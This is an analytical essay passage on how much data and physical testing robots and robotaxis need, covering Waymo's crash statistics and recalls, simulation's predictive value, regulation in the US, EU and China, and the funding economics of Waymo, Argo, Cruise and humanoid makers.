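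Variety helped more than volume in most of the direct comparisons. Generalist tested eight datasets from different suppliers and concluded that quality and variety mattered more than the number of hours. In EgoVerse, filming in more places reduced prediction errors in unfamiliar places, while filming longer in the same places soon stopped helping much. EgoVerse measured this only on recordings of people, so the effect on robots is less certain. Customers of Memories.ai now ask for more kinds of workplace and for wrist cameras that show exactly when a hand touches an object.

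Doubling a dataset costs more as the dataset grows. At 100 to 300 yuan an hour, going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours costs $140,000 to $430,000, while going from 1 million to 2 million costs $14 million to $43 million. Under EgoScale's formula, both steps reduce the error by the same amount. A company with a million hours of ordinary recordings might therefore learn more by spending the money on recordings of places and tasks missing from its data, recordings that include touch, or a few thousand hours from its own robots.

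## How much testing must happen in the physical world

A company that has trained a policy on the right recordings still has to measure how often the policy fails. If failures are rare, this can take longer than collecting the recordings did.

### Counting trials without a failure

Suppose a policy fails with probability $p$ on each attempt, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of $n$ attempts with no failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, testers need so many attempts that a policy failing at that rate would get through all of them at most 5% of the time:

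$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If an attempt takes two minutes, including the time to put everything back, the cost is:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 |

A hundred robots running the same policy could finish the last row in just over four days. Testing short tasks therefore ties up machines and staff more than it takes calendar time.

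These numbers are minimums. If one trial fails, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. A robot also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One that fails once in 2,000 attempts, half the target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 attempts without a failure. One that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the work the robot will do. Three thousand folds of the same shirt on the same table show that the robot can fold that shirt, but they are very weak evidence that it can fold jumpers.

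### The same calculation for cars

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, developers would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. Google's whole test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles by the time of the report. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the full distance.

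Measuring an improvement takes much longer. If the human rate is $\lambda_0$ and the car's true rate is $\lambda$, the miles required are roughly

$$n = \lambda \left( \frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda} \right)^2$$

where 1.645 gives 95% confidence and 0.842 gives an 80% chance that the test detects a real improvement. The gap between the two rates is squared, so small improvements are extremely expensive to confirm. For a car that kills 20% fewer people than human drivers do, the answer is 11 billion miles. For a car that kills 5% fewer, it is 215 billion.

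Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove self-driving cars are safe by test driving them before launch, and that some uncertainty will remain whatever developers do. They were right about launch, since Waymo opened its public service after driving a tiny fraction of the miles that such proof requires.

### Three hundred million miles

By October 2026, Waymo's cars had driven over 300 million miles without a human driver, according to Alphabet's chief executive, quoted in Sina Auto's *Alphabet首席执行官：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超过3亿英里* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million more each quarter. The total exceeds the 275 million miles in the RAND study, but it doesn't settle whether the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers do.

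The requirement of 275 million miles applies only if nobody has died. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Nothing in this account suggests that the Waymo caused his death, but Waymo's own comparisons count crashes regardless of fault. Counting one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, which Waymo would reach about eight months after October at its current pace, and counting two raises it to nearly 580 million.

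The national rate is also an imperfect comparison. It covers motorways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles are involved, so counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo car against Waymo tends to make its rate look too high by comparison.

But the RAND study's billions of miles are needed to detect a modest improvement in safety, and Waymo's improvement may be large. If its cars had a death rate 80% below the human one, 600 million miles would give them about an 85% chance of showing that they are safer. Waymo could reach that total by spring 2028 without growing. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans to expand its fleet fivefold, to 20,000 cars, which would let it reach the total much sooner.

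### What a software update does to old evidence

All this treats 300 million miles as the record of one driver, but Waymo changed its software many times over those miles. An update can introduce failures that the old version didn't have.

Waymo's cars had long had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. The updated software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the red lights were still flashing. The older feature had been harmless until then, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car-safety regulator. The cars' correct encounters with school buses before the update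 were therefore poor evidence about how the new version would behave.

Waymo began installing a fix eleven weeks after the release. At its spring 2026 pace, the fleet drives about 43 million miles in eleven weeks. Even with no deaths, that distance would only show that the version's death rate is below 7 per 100 million miles, a limit more than six times the human rate. A single version is therefore unlikely to drive enough miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate.

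Injury rates are much easier to test. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about three injury crashes in the 3.9 million miles they drive each week, and human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. A week or two is therefore enough to show that a new version still injures people less often than human drivers do. Detecting that it is worse than the previous version takes longer, about three weeks if the update doubled the injury rate and more than a year if the update raised the rate by 20%.

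Miles driven on earlier versions of the software still have some value as evidence, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. How much depends on the reasons for thinking the update is harmless. A researcher made a similar point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list replying to the RAND study. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the researcher thought it more realistic to ask how much driving adds to the confidence they already have.

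As a simplified example, suppose a car's death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or three times it, and engineers are 90% sure that it's the lower one. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 99.5% sure. If they had started at 50%, they would reach only 96%. Good evidence from before launch can therefore replace a lot of driving, but engineers who start out overconfident will still be overconfident after the test miles.

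### Waymo's crash record by severity

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same places. The most detailed comparison covers 170.7 million driverless miles through December 2025. In September 2026, Waymo extended the comparison to 270 million miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

| Crashes involving | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Reduction to December 2025 | Reduction to June 2026 |
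|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.90 | 0.71 | 82% | 82% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 1.63 | 0.28 | 83% | – |
| Serious injury or death | 0.22 | 0.02 | 92% | 95% |

The human rates come from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, but doesn't correct the other two rows for unreported crashes, which probably makes Waymo look worse by comparison in those rows.

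The most important row is based on very few events. Waymo's cars had about 3 serious crashes by December, where people would have had about 38. If the figure for people is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 77% to 98%. So the reduction is real and large, but nobody can tell from these data whether Waymo's cars are four or fifty times safer than people.

Waymo's researchers have published earlier versions of this work in a peer-reviewed journal. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarizes their study of 56.7 million miles, which found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections. In the December data, human drivers would have had 262 such crashes with injuries, and Waymo's cars had 10. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, at 44%, probably because a car can do little about the driver behind it.

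Insurance claims support the same conclusion and avoid some of the problems with police reports. They also allow a comparison with people driving new cars that have modern driver-assistance features. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers over 25.3 million miles, according to the review of earlier work in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

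The best independent check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund. It found 68% fewer crashes, a smaller reduction than Waymo reports, partly because it included crashes without injuries. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The IIHS read the federal reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept the 22% that it judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 64 of these involved driverless Waymos, so allowing for chance alone, the overall reduction could be anywhere between about 60% and 76%. If the IIHS had judged twice as many of Waymo's crashes to be reportable, the reduction would have been 37%.

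The two comparisons give different results for San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, 90%, while IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) finds a 35% reduction in all reportable crashes, against 76% in Phoenix. Waymo's own injury rate is similar in every city, but the human rate it uses for comparison is nearly four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. If people in San Francisco report fewer minor crashes, they look safer than they are. The size of the reduction in one city depends heavily on how researchers estimate human crash rates, which are harder to measure than Waymo's.

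Critics often say the average human driver is a low bar, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. This criticism is stronger for minor crashes, where Waymo's advantage is smaller, than for serious ones. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Even if sober drivers had 41% fewer serious crashes than the average, Waymo's rate would still be about 90% below theirs. TechSpot also points out that the share of crashes that happen in the dark is higher for Waymo than for human drivers, which is surprising because lidar and radar don't need light.

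Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's American rivals, because the federal government requires companies to report crashes but not miles driven. Teoh and colleagues add that fleets will soon be too large for people to read every crash report by hand.

### Failures that the averages missed

Waymo's average crash rate stayed low while its cars were making some alarming mistakes.

The school-bus fix passed Waymo's validation tests and was on every car by 17 November 2025, but the problem continued. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after it. Claims Journal reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while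 a student was crossing. Waymo said when it filed the recall that none of these incidents had caused a collision.

In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo drove into a flooded stretch of road. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because of this one incident, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026).

The freeway failures came in groups. Six Waymo cars drove past signs into closed construction zones in Phoenix on two days in April. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction around San Francisco, partly because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covered 3,871 vehicles.

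The $3/p$ rule assumes that trials are independent, and these groups of failures violate that assumption. Seven cars running the same program can easily make the same unusual mistake on the same day when they meet the same cones, which seven human drivers would be unlikely to do. A large fleet can therefore look safe for a long time and then fail many times at once. Because Waymo's published comparison leaves out freeways, it would not have included a crash in one of these zones.

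Some incidents are harder to judge. In January 2026 a Waymo hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation. An attentive human driver might have hit the child harder, or might have slowed down earlier because of the other children and the crossing guard. Investigators have to reconstruct the scene to judge this, because crash rates don't show what a human driver would have done in a particular case.

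### How developers test with fewer physical miles

The quickest way to shorten testing is to count events that happen more often than the one that matters. By the RAND formula, confirming a 20% improvement in the rate of deaths takes 11 billion miles, compared with 161 million for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes. Waymo's collisions in California, for example, fell by far too much in a single quarter to be chance. The first school-bus incidents exposed a dangerous fault before it had caused any collisions.

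This shortcut works only if the rates of frequent and rare events change roughly in proportion. Waymo's cars have 68% fewer reportable crashes than human drivers but 95% fewer serious ones, so an estimate based on minor crashes would understate the reduction in serious ones. For another design, the same method could overstate it. If a robot drops fewer cups as its grasp improves, that isn't evidence that it will stop when a child steps in front of it.

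Developers can also replay old sensor data through new software and check what it would have done, which lets them test an update on millions of miles overnight. But the other drivers in a recording can't react. If the new software would have braked earlier, the car behind still moves as it did originally.

In a simulation the other road users can respond, and engineers can repeat a dangerous scene as often as they like. Waymo has reconstructed fatal human crashes with its own software in place of one of the drivers, and Waymo (2023) cites this work alongside its first million driverless miles. The gain can be enormous because simulated cars don't have to drive the uneventful miles in between. If scene $i$ comes up $f_i$ times per mile and the car fails in a share $q_i$ of such scenes, the overall failure rate is

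$$\lambda = \sum_i f_i\, q_i$$

If a type of scene occurs once in a million miles and the car fails in one of every thousand such scenes, establishing that failure rate would take about 3 billion miles on the road but only 3,000 runs in simulation. Real driving is then needed only to measure how often the scene occurs, $f_i$, and recordings of ordinary human trips can provide that.

The formula leaves out any scene that nobody thought of. For example, engineers might not think to test a flooded high-speed road until a car has driven into one. World models help by generating many variations of a scene, with different weather, road layouts and pedestrians, but engineers still need evidence that the variations look and behave like real scenes.

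Companies can combine all this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a robotaxi, a company might rely on simulation for rare scenes, track tests for braking, supervised driving for everyday traffic, and remote staff for situations the software can't handle. Waymo says that it puts its software through a formal safety review before deployment and that it has published the criteria.

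Narrowing the stated use can reduce how much testing a system needs. After the flood, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from roads likely to flood while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA (2026). The company then had to show only that its cars would avoid floods, not that they could handle them. Robot makers can also reduce testing by limiting the hardware. If an arm's motors are too weak to injure anyone, engineers can confirm that with a few measurements, and the policy then needs only enough trials to show that it doesn't drop too many parcels.

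### How well simulated tests predict physical robots

Simulated success rates are often badly wrong for robots that handle objects. HARBOR's box-lifting policy, for example, never failed in one simulator but rarely worked on the real robot.

Simulations are better at ranking policies. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues built simulated copies of common laboratory set-ups and ran the same policies in the simulated and physical versions. For Google's robot, the correlation between simulated and physical success averaged about 0.92 across three kinds of task. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind instead used a world model to generate videos of a two-armed robot. The team compared these videos with more than 1,600 physical trials of eight versions of the robot's policy and found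 that the videos predicted which versions would do better.

A correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real results is good enough to discard the worst of a dozen candidates without testing them on a robot, but it doesn't help much in measuring reliability beyond 99%. If a simulator gives the wrong result on even one attempt in a hundred, it can't be used to distinguish a policy that fails once in a hundred attempts from one that fails once in a thousand.

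Simulation can also reduce the number of physical trials needed, but not eliminate them. Testers run the same attempts in simulation and in the physical world, measure the simulator's error, and use it to correct the results of a much larger set of simulated attempts. The reduction depends on how well the simulator predicts the results of individual attempts. If the paired results have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of physical trials needed falls, at best, to $1-\rho^2$ of the original. A correlation of 0.7 would cut it by about half, and 0.9 by about four fifths.

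Without such help, comparing policies takes many hours. The table shows how many trials are needed for an 80% chance of detecting that one policy fails half as often as another, again assuming each trial takes two minutes.

| Success rates to tell apart | Trials of each policy | Total robot-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | About 430 | 29 |
| 99% and 99.5% | About 4,700 | 310 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | About 47,000 | 3,100 |

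Shared benchmarks, which laboratories use to compare their policies, take many hours of robot time for this reason. Wu and colleagues gave their policy 15 trials of each of 100 tasks. At two minutes a trial, that is 50 hours per policy on each kind of robot. *RoboArena* (2025) spread the work across seven academic institutions, which ran over 600 blind comparisons between pairs of policies. At the same speed, ranking just seven policies this way would take about 40 hours of robot time.

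Automatic resets and success checks, like those in ENPIRE, would remove much of the human labour. They would also allow testing at night, though the robot wouldn't fold any faster.

### What regulators require

American rules mostly take effect once cars are on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA doesn't approve driving software before launch. The agency requires companies to report crashes, and it can investigate defects and seek recalls. According to IIHS, California has also required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes that cause any damage since 2014. The state issues permits in stages. This system lets companies gather driverless miles early, but it relies on regulators noticing faults quickly. NHTSA opened its inquiry into whether the school-bus fix had worked a year after the fix was made.

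The European Union requires fully automated vehicles to be approved before they go into use. Under Regulation 2022/1426, a manufacturer has to submit a safety argument, pass audits and tests on tracks and roads, and keep reporting on safety afterwards. The regulation accepts simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that the simulator is credible. Its original version also limited manufacturers to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and a fleet that small would need many years to produce statistics like Waymo's.

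China issues permits in stages, from supervised tests to paid driverless service. National trial rules from 2021 required a company to test for 240 hours or 1,000 kilometres in the planned area, without an at-fault crash, before it could carry passengers in a demonstration. By the $3/p$ rule, 1,000 kilometres without a crash shows only that the car crashes less than about once every 330 kilometres. The requirement is a basic check, and much of the protection comes from supervision and limits on where the cars can drive. The Ministry of Transport's 2023 guidelines called for at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis.

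Robots that handle objects face less specific rules. European machinery law requires a manufacturer to assess a robot's hazards and reduce them before selling it, but doesn't prescribe a number of trials. So for most warehouse robots, the customer decides how reliable the policy must be. A customer who accepts one dropped parcel in a hundred needs only about ten robot-hours of testing after each update.

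## How long investors must pay before revenue covers costs

Companies that build driverless cars or general-purpose robots pay for data, machines, testing and staff years before they earn much revenue. Each year of delay forces investors to fund another year of losses and wait longer for any profit. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year needs a payoff twice as large for every five years of waiting, since $1.15^5$ is about 2. A project can therefore lose its funding if its technology improves too slowly.

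### Waymo's first seventeen years

Google spent about $1.1 billion on self-driving cars from 2009 to 2015, according to court documents from Waymo's lawsuit against Uber. Waymo became a separate company within Alphabet, Google's parent, in 2016. It first took money from outside investors in 2020.

| Date | Amount | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About $3 billion | Shares |
| June 2021 | $2.5 billion | Shares |
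| October 2024 | $5.6 billion | Shares |
| February 2026 | $16 billion | Shares |
| October 2026 | $5 billion | Loan |

The share sales total about $27 billion, which matches the figure from the electric-vehicle site evmagz. Much of this came from Alphabet, which also took part in the 2024 round (Heinzl and Ludlow, 2024, *Waymo closes $5.6 billion funding round from Alphabet, others*). Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) lists more than a dozen outside investors in the February round, which valued the company at $126 billion. But Alphabet was expected to supply $13 billion of that round's $16 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026). If it did, outside investors put in about $3 billion.

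om.co's *Is Waymo Worth $126 Billion?* (2026) calculates that investors valued Waymo at 360 times its annual revenue at the time, compared with three or four times for Uber. Paying that much makes sense only if they expect Waymo to become many times larger.

The October loan was Waymo's first. Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led it, and the interest rate was 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026). That margin alone costs Waymo about $260 million a year. FutureSearch's *Waymo Profitability Forecast* (2026), whose author used to work at Waymo, estimates that rides bring in roughly $130 million a quarter, so the margin would take about half of Waymo's ride revenue.

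While Waymo was still seeking the loan, a source told the credit-news service Octus that the deal would be among the largest financings ever for a company that loses money even before interest, tax and depreciation. Lenders don't share in the gains if Waymo becomes very valuable, so they must think it can probably repay them. They may also be counting on Alphabet not to let it fail.

### How many rides would cover the loss

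Alphabet doesn't publish Waymo's profit or loss. It includes Waymo in a division called Other Bets, which had revenue of $372 million and an operating loss of $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The third-quarter loss was $1.12 billion in 2024 and $1.43 billion in 2025 (Alphabet, 2025), so it grew by more than 80% from 2024 to 2026. Revenue is harder to compare because Verily, a health company, left the division in early 2026.

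Suppose the whole loss were Waymo's and continued at this level. If $m$ is the margin on a ride, meaning what is left of the fare after the costs of providing that ride, then the number of extra rides Waymo would need each week is

$$\frac{\$2.05 \text{ billion}}{13 \text{ weeks} \times m} \approx \frac{\$158 \text{ million}}{m}$$

This is about 16 million rides a week at a margin of $10 per ride, or 32 million at $5. Waymo gives over half a million. The numbers are large but not absurd, since Uber handled about 270 million trips a week, including deliveries, in the third quarter of 2025.

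The calculation probably overstates how many extra rides Waymo needs. Some of the loss comes from other businesses, and much of the rest probably comes from expansion. Waymo pays to map new cities, test cars there and hire local staff months before it sells any rides in them. If it stopped expanding, these costs would mostly disappear while the established cities kept earning. If half of the loss comes from expansion, Waymo would need 8 million extra rides a week at a $10 margin.

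In other ways, the loss understates how much money Waymo needs. An operating loss doesn't include interest on the loan. Waymo pays for a new car at the start, but the cost is added to the loss only gradually, as the car loses value. A company also can't cut all its development spending once it stops expanding, because it still has to fix problems such as the one with school buses.

### What changes the margin

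The average fare is about $18, according to om.co. Suppose that charging, cleaning, repairs and insurance cost $5 a ride, that a car lasts five years and works 16 hours a day, and that a remote helper costs $30 an hour. Then the margin is

$$m = 18 - 5 - \frac{C}{5 \times 365 \times n} - \frac{16 \times 30}{k\,n}$$

where $C$ is the cost of a car, $n$ is the number of rides it gives each day and $k$ is the number of cars for each helper on duty. om.co puts the cost of Waymo's Jaguars at about $175,000, of which $100,000 is for sensors and computers, and guesses that the next model will cost $75,000 in all. FutureSearch estimates about 20 rides per car per day and a ceiling of around 40.

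| Case | Margin per ride | Extra weekly rides to cover the whole loss | Extra weekly rides to cover half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $175,000 car, 20 rides a day, one helper per 10 cars | $5.81 | 27 million | 14 million |
| Same, but one helper per 40 cars | $7.61 | 21 million | 10 million |
| Same as the first, but 30 rides a day | $8.20 | 19 million | 10 million |
| Same as the first, but a $75,000 car | $8.55 | 18 million | 9 million |
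| All three improvements | $11.23 | 14 million | 7 million |

The improvements reduce the number of extra cars needed even more. To cover half the loss, Waymo would need about 97,000 extra cars in the first case and 33,000 in the last.

Remote helpers are probably a smaller cost than they appear in the table. At California's rate of about four stops per 100 rides, and five minutes a stop, the help costs 10 cents a ride. A helper who was always busy could handle about 240 cars. Helpers need some spare time in case several cars get stuck at once, but even with plenty of it, their cost is unlikely to determine whether Waymo makes money.

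Empty driving costs more. FutureSearch cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Waymo spends about $1.40 a mile. Hubbard puts the average California ride in the third quarter at 4.25 miles, but Waymo drove nearly half of all its miles without a rider, so it drove 8.2 miles for each ride it sold. If the estimate covers every mile driven, a ride costs Waymo $11.40 and leaves a margin of about $6.60. With the previous quarter's share of empty miles, the same ride would have cost about $10.10.

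Fares matter more than any of this. One rider who likes Waymo paid $125 for a trip from San Francisco to Stanford, found Uber cheaper, and doubts he will do it again (om.co). If competition cut the average fare by $5, the margin in the first case would fall to 81 cents per ride, and Waymo would need almost 200 million rides a week to cover the whole loss. In the last case it would need 25 million. Cheap cars would therefore also help Waymo withstand a price war with Tesla, whose costs Morgan Stanley estimates at 81 cents a mile.

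### A cheaper car and a larger fleet

Waymo's new car, the Ojai, has 42% fewer sensors than the Jaguar, and the Chinese carmaker Zeekr supplies the base vehicle for about $32,000. FutureSearch says an Ojai could pay for itself in three or four months, counting only the price of the base vehicle and assuming 30 rides a day. At $75,000 per car and 20 rides a day, with the same margin per ride, it would take about 11 months. That is still a short time for a car that may last five years, but neither figure includes what Waymo spends on developing the software.

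The low price also depends on trade policy. FutureSearch reports an effective import duty of nearly 127%, which would add about $41,000 to each car if the $32,000 price doesn't already include it. It estimates a 33% chance that the federal government will restrict imports of the Ojai by mid-2027. Waymo has also ordered cars from Hyundai's factory in Georgia, but FutureSearch doesn't expect them to carry paying passengers until about May 2027.

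Waymo plans to use some of the loan to expand its fleet from 4,000 cars to 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*), but it will probably miss that date. It had been adding at most 300 cars a month, and at that rate the next 4,000 would take more than a year.

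All 16,000 new cars would cost $1.2 billion at $75,000 each. If each car gave 20 rides a day at a margin of $10 per ride, the fleet would earn about $290 million a quarter, a seventh of the loss at Other Bets. So even if the plan succeeds, Waymo will still need money from investors unless it also spends less on expansion and development. FutureSearch expects no meaningful profit before 2029, twenty years after Google began working on self-driving cars.

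### Argo AI and Cruise ran out of support

Two of Waymo's main American rivals closed before reaching this stage. One was Argo AI, which engineers from Google and Uber founded in 2016. Ford promised it $1 billion the next year, and Volkswagen added $2.6 billion in cash and assets in 2020. In May 2022 Argo began driving in Miami and Austin without safety drivers. Five months later it shut down, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion.

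Ford said Argo had been unable to attract new investors. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous cars at large scale were still a long way off, and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to build the technology itself. Ford moved its spending to driver-assistance features that it could sell sooner.

General Motors bought Cruise in 2016 and spent more than $10 billion on it. By 2022 Cruise was selling driverless rides in San Francisco. In October 2023 a car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for failing to report the dragging properly. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, saying they would take too much time and money to expand in an increasingly competitive market. GM expected to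 save over $1 billion a year.

Argo is a clearer example than Cruise of a company that failed for lack of money, because it was making progress and had not had an accident like Cruise's. That accident and Cruise's handling of it destroyed much of the trust the company needed to raise more money. Closing Cruise may also have been sensible, since GM would have had to spend billions more to catch up with Waymo.

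The owners also differed in how much they could afford to lose. In 2023 GM lost $2.7 billion on Cruise, nearly a fifth of what its other businesses earned, which left an adjusted operating profit of $12.4 billion. Alphabet's Other Bets used up about 5% of what the rest of the company earned in the third quarter of 2026. Waymo raised more in its February 2026 round than Ford, Volkswagen and GM had put into these two rivals in total.

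Investment in driverless cars continued after the closures. Waymo raised $5.6 billion less than two months before GM gave up on robotaxis. Investors had become more selective and favored the company that was furthest ahead. Tesla avoided much of the wait for revenue by selling ordinary cars to the people who collected its driving data.

### Twelve billion dollars for humanoids

Humanoid makers are much earlier in this process. They had raised nearly $12 billion of venture capital in 2026 by late November, more than twice the record set in all of 2025, according to figures Lichtenberg cites from the data company Dealroom.

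Their sales are growing but still small by comparison. China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, shipped 23,000 in the first half of 2026. At an average price of $20,000, a little above the $16,000 that Unitree first charged for its G1, those robots would have brought in $460 million. This is a rough guess, because larger industrial humanoids cost more and some newer models cost far less. Even if the true figure were twice that, investors would still be putting in several times as much as customers.

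Many of those customers use the robots for research, teaching or data collection rather than labour. Unitree said it shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and most of its humanoid revenue came from research and education. UBTech, another Chinese maker, announced orders in late 2025 from centres that use robots to collect training data, including a 159 million yuan ($22 million) order from a centre in Zigong. Part of the industry's revenue therefore comes from its own spending on development. If investors and local governments cut that spending, humanoid sales would fall too.

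Shipment figures don't separate pilots from lasting deployments, but the best-known factory and warehouse projects have been small. Figure's robots spent 11 months at a BMW plant in South Carolina and ran for about 1,250 hours, well under a year of full-time work for one person. Agility Robotics' Digit had moved 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO by November 2025, about 17 months after the companies signed a commercial contract, or roughly 200 crates a day. Each of Ambi's machines sorts more than 200 parcels in half an hour, though parcels are lighter than crates and Ambi's machines don't have to walk.

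Andrei Danescu, who runs the warehouse-robot company Dexory, told Lichtenberg that a stricter test is whether a robot has been working at a hundred sites for a year or two, because anyone can put together a demonstration. His own robots already work for large customers, so he has an interest in promoting this test, but it is a good one. It measures reliability and shows whether customers keep paying once the novelty has gone.

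The price of the robot isn't the main obstacle. A $20,000 humanoid that worked 4,000 hours a year for three years would cost $1.67 an hour. If an operator who cost $30 an hour had to control it 3.6% of the time, as with Ultra's packing robot, that would add $1.08. Even at half the speed of a human worker, the robot would do an hour's worth of human work for about $5.50, before repairs and software. Factories in rich countries would buy enormous numbers of robots that could do this. They haven't yet, which is good evidence that today's humanoids can't do enough useful work, or can't do it reliably.

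To repay investors, humanoid makers would have to sell on a much larger scale. Suppose each working robot earned its maker $10,000 a year after all other costs. Earning back the $12 billion invested in 2026 would take 1.2 million robot-years, even if investors made no profit. That is 400,000 robots working for three years each, and building that many would take almost nine years at China's 2026 production rate.

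### What warehouse robots did differently

Robots that do narrower work have needed much less money to reach paying customers. Kiva Systems, founded in 2003, made low robots that followed markers on the floor, slid under shelves and carried them to workers, who did all the grasping. Amazon bought the company for $775 million in 2012 and had a million robots in its warehouses by mid-2025. Symbotic, which automates warehouses for Walmart and others, had revenue of about $2.2 billion in the year to September 2025. That is several times what Waymo earns from rides, though Symbotic still made a small loss.

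Dexory's robots drive along warehouse aisles and scan the shelves, but don't handle goods. The company sells customers an up-to-date record of where everything is. Dexory has raised $280 million since 2015, less than Other Bets loses in two weeks.

In *Tips For Building and Deploying Robots*, Brooks advises robot makers to keep costs down by using motors and batteries that other industries already buy by the million, because a company that ships a few robots a week has no power to bargain with suppliers. He also advises against robots that need changes to the building, such as special floors or radio beacons. Such changes make the engineering easier, but the customer has to pay for them and wait for the installation.

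Kiva and Symbotic are exceptions to the second piece of advice, since both rebuilt much of the warehouse around their robots. This can work for a customer as large as Amazon or Walmart, which can spread the cost over a huge number of orders. For smaller customers, Brooks's advice is a good argument for humanoids, which in principle fit into buildings designed for people. But a wheeled robot can also use the flat floor and Wi-Fi that the owner installed for human workers, and it is much easier to make reliable.

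Early revenue doesn't guarantee that a company survives. iRobot, which Brooks co-founded, made 70,000 Roombas in its first batch and later sold millions a year. It still filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, after years of competition from cheaper Chinese vacuum cleaners. If hardware prices keep falling, customers will buy more robots, but some companies that paid to develop them won't get their money back.

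### If funding contracts before robots are reliable

The $21 billion Waymo raised in 2026 would cover about ten quarters of losses at the current rate, or until roughly the middle of 2028. The money could last longer, because some of the loss belongs to other businesses and some is pay in shares, which doesn't use cash. It could run out sooner if Waymo buys cars as quickly as it plans to. Either way, if FutureSearch is right about profits, Waymo will probably have to raise more.

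Alphabet can easily afford to help. It made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter, but its shares then lost $482 billion in value in one day. Hong reports that analysts blamed the search business, and that shareholders were also unhappy with Alphabet's spending. Its capital spending had more than doubled in a year to $51.4 billion, mostly for AI. If shareholders force Alphabet to spend less, Waymo would be an obvious place to cut, but Waymo could respond by entering new cities more slowly and keeping the ones that earn the most. Argo didn't have that option because it had no significant business to fall back on.

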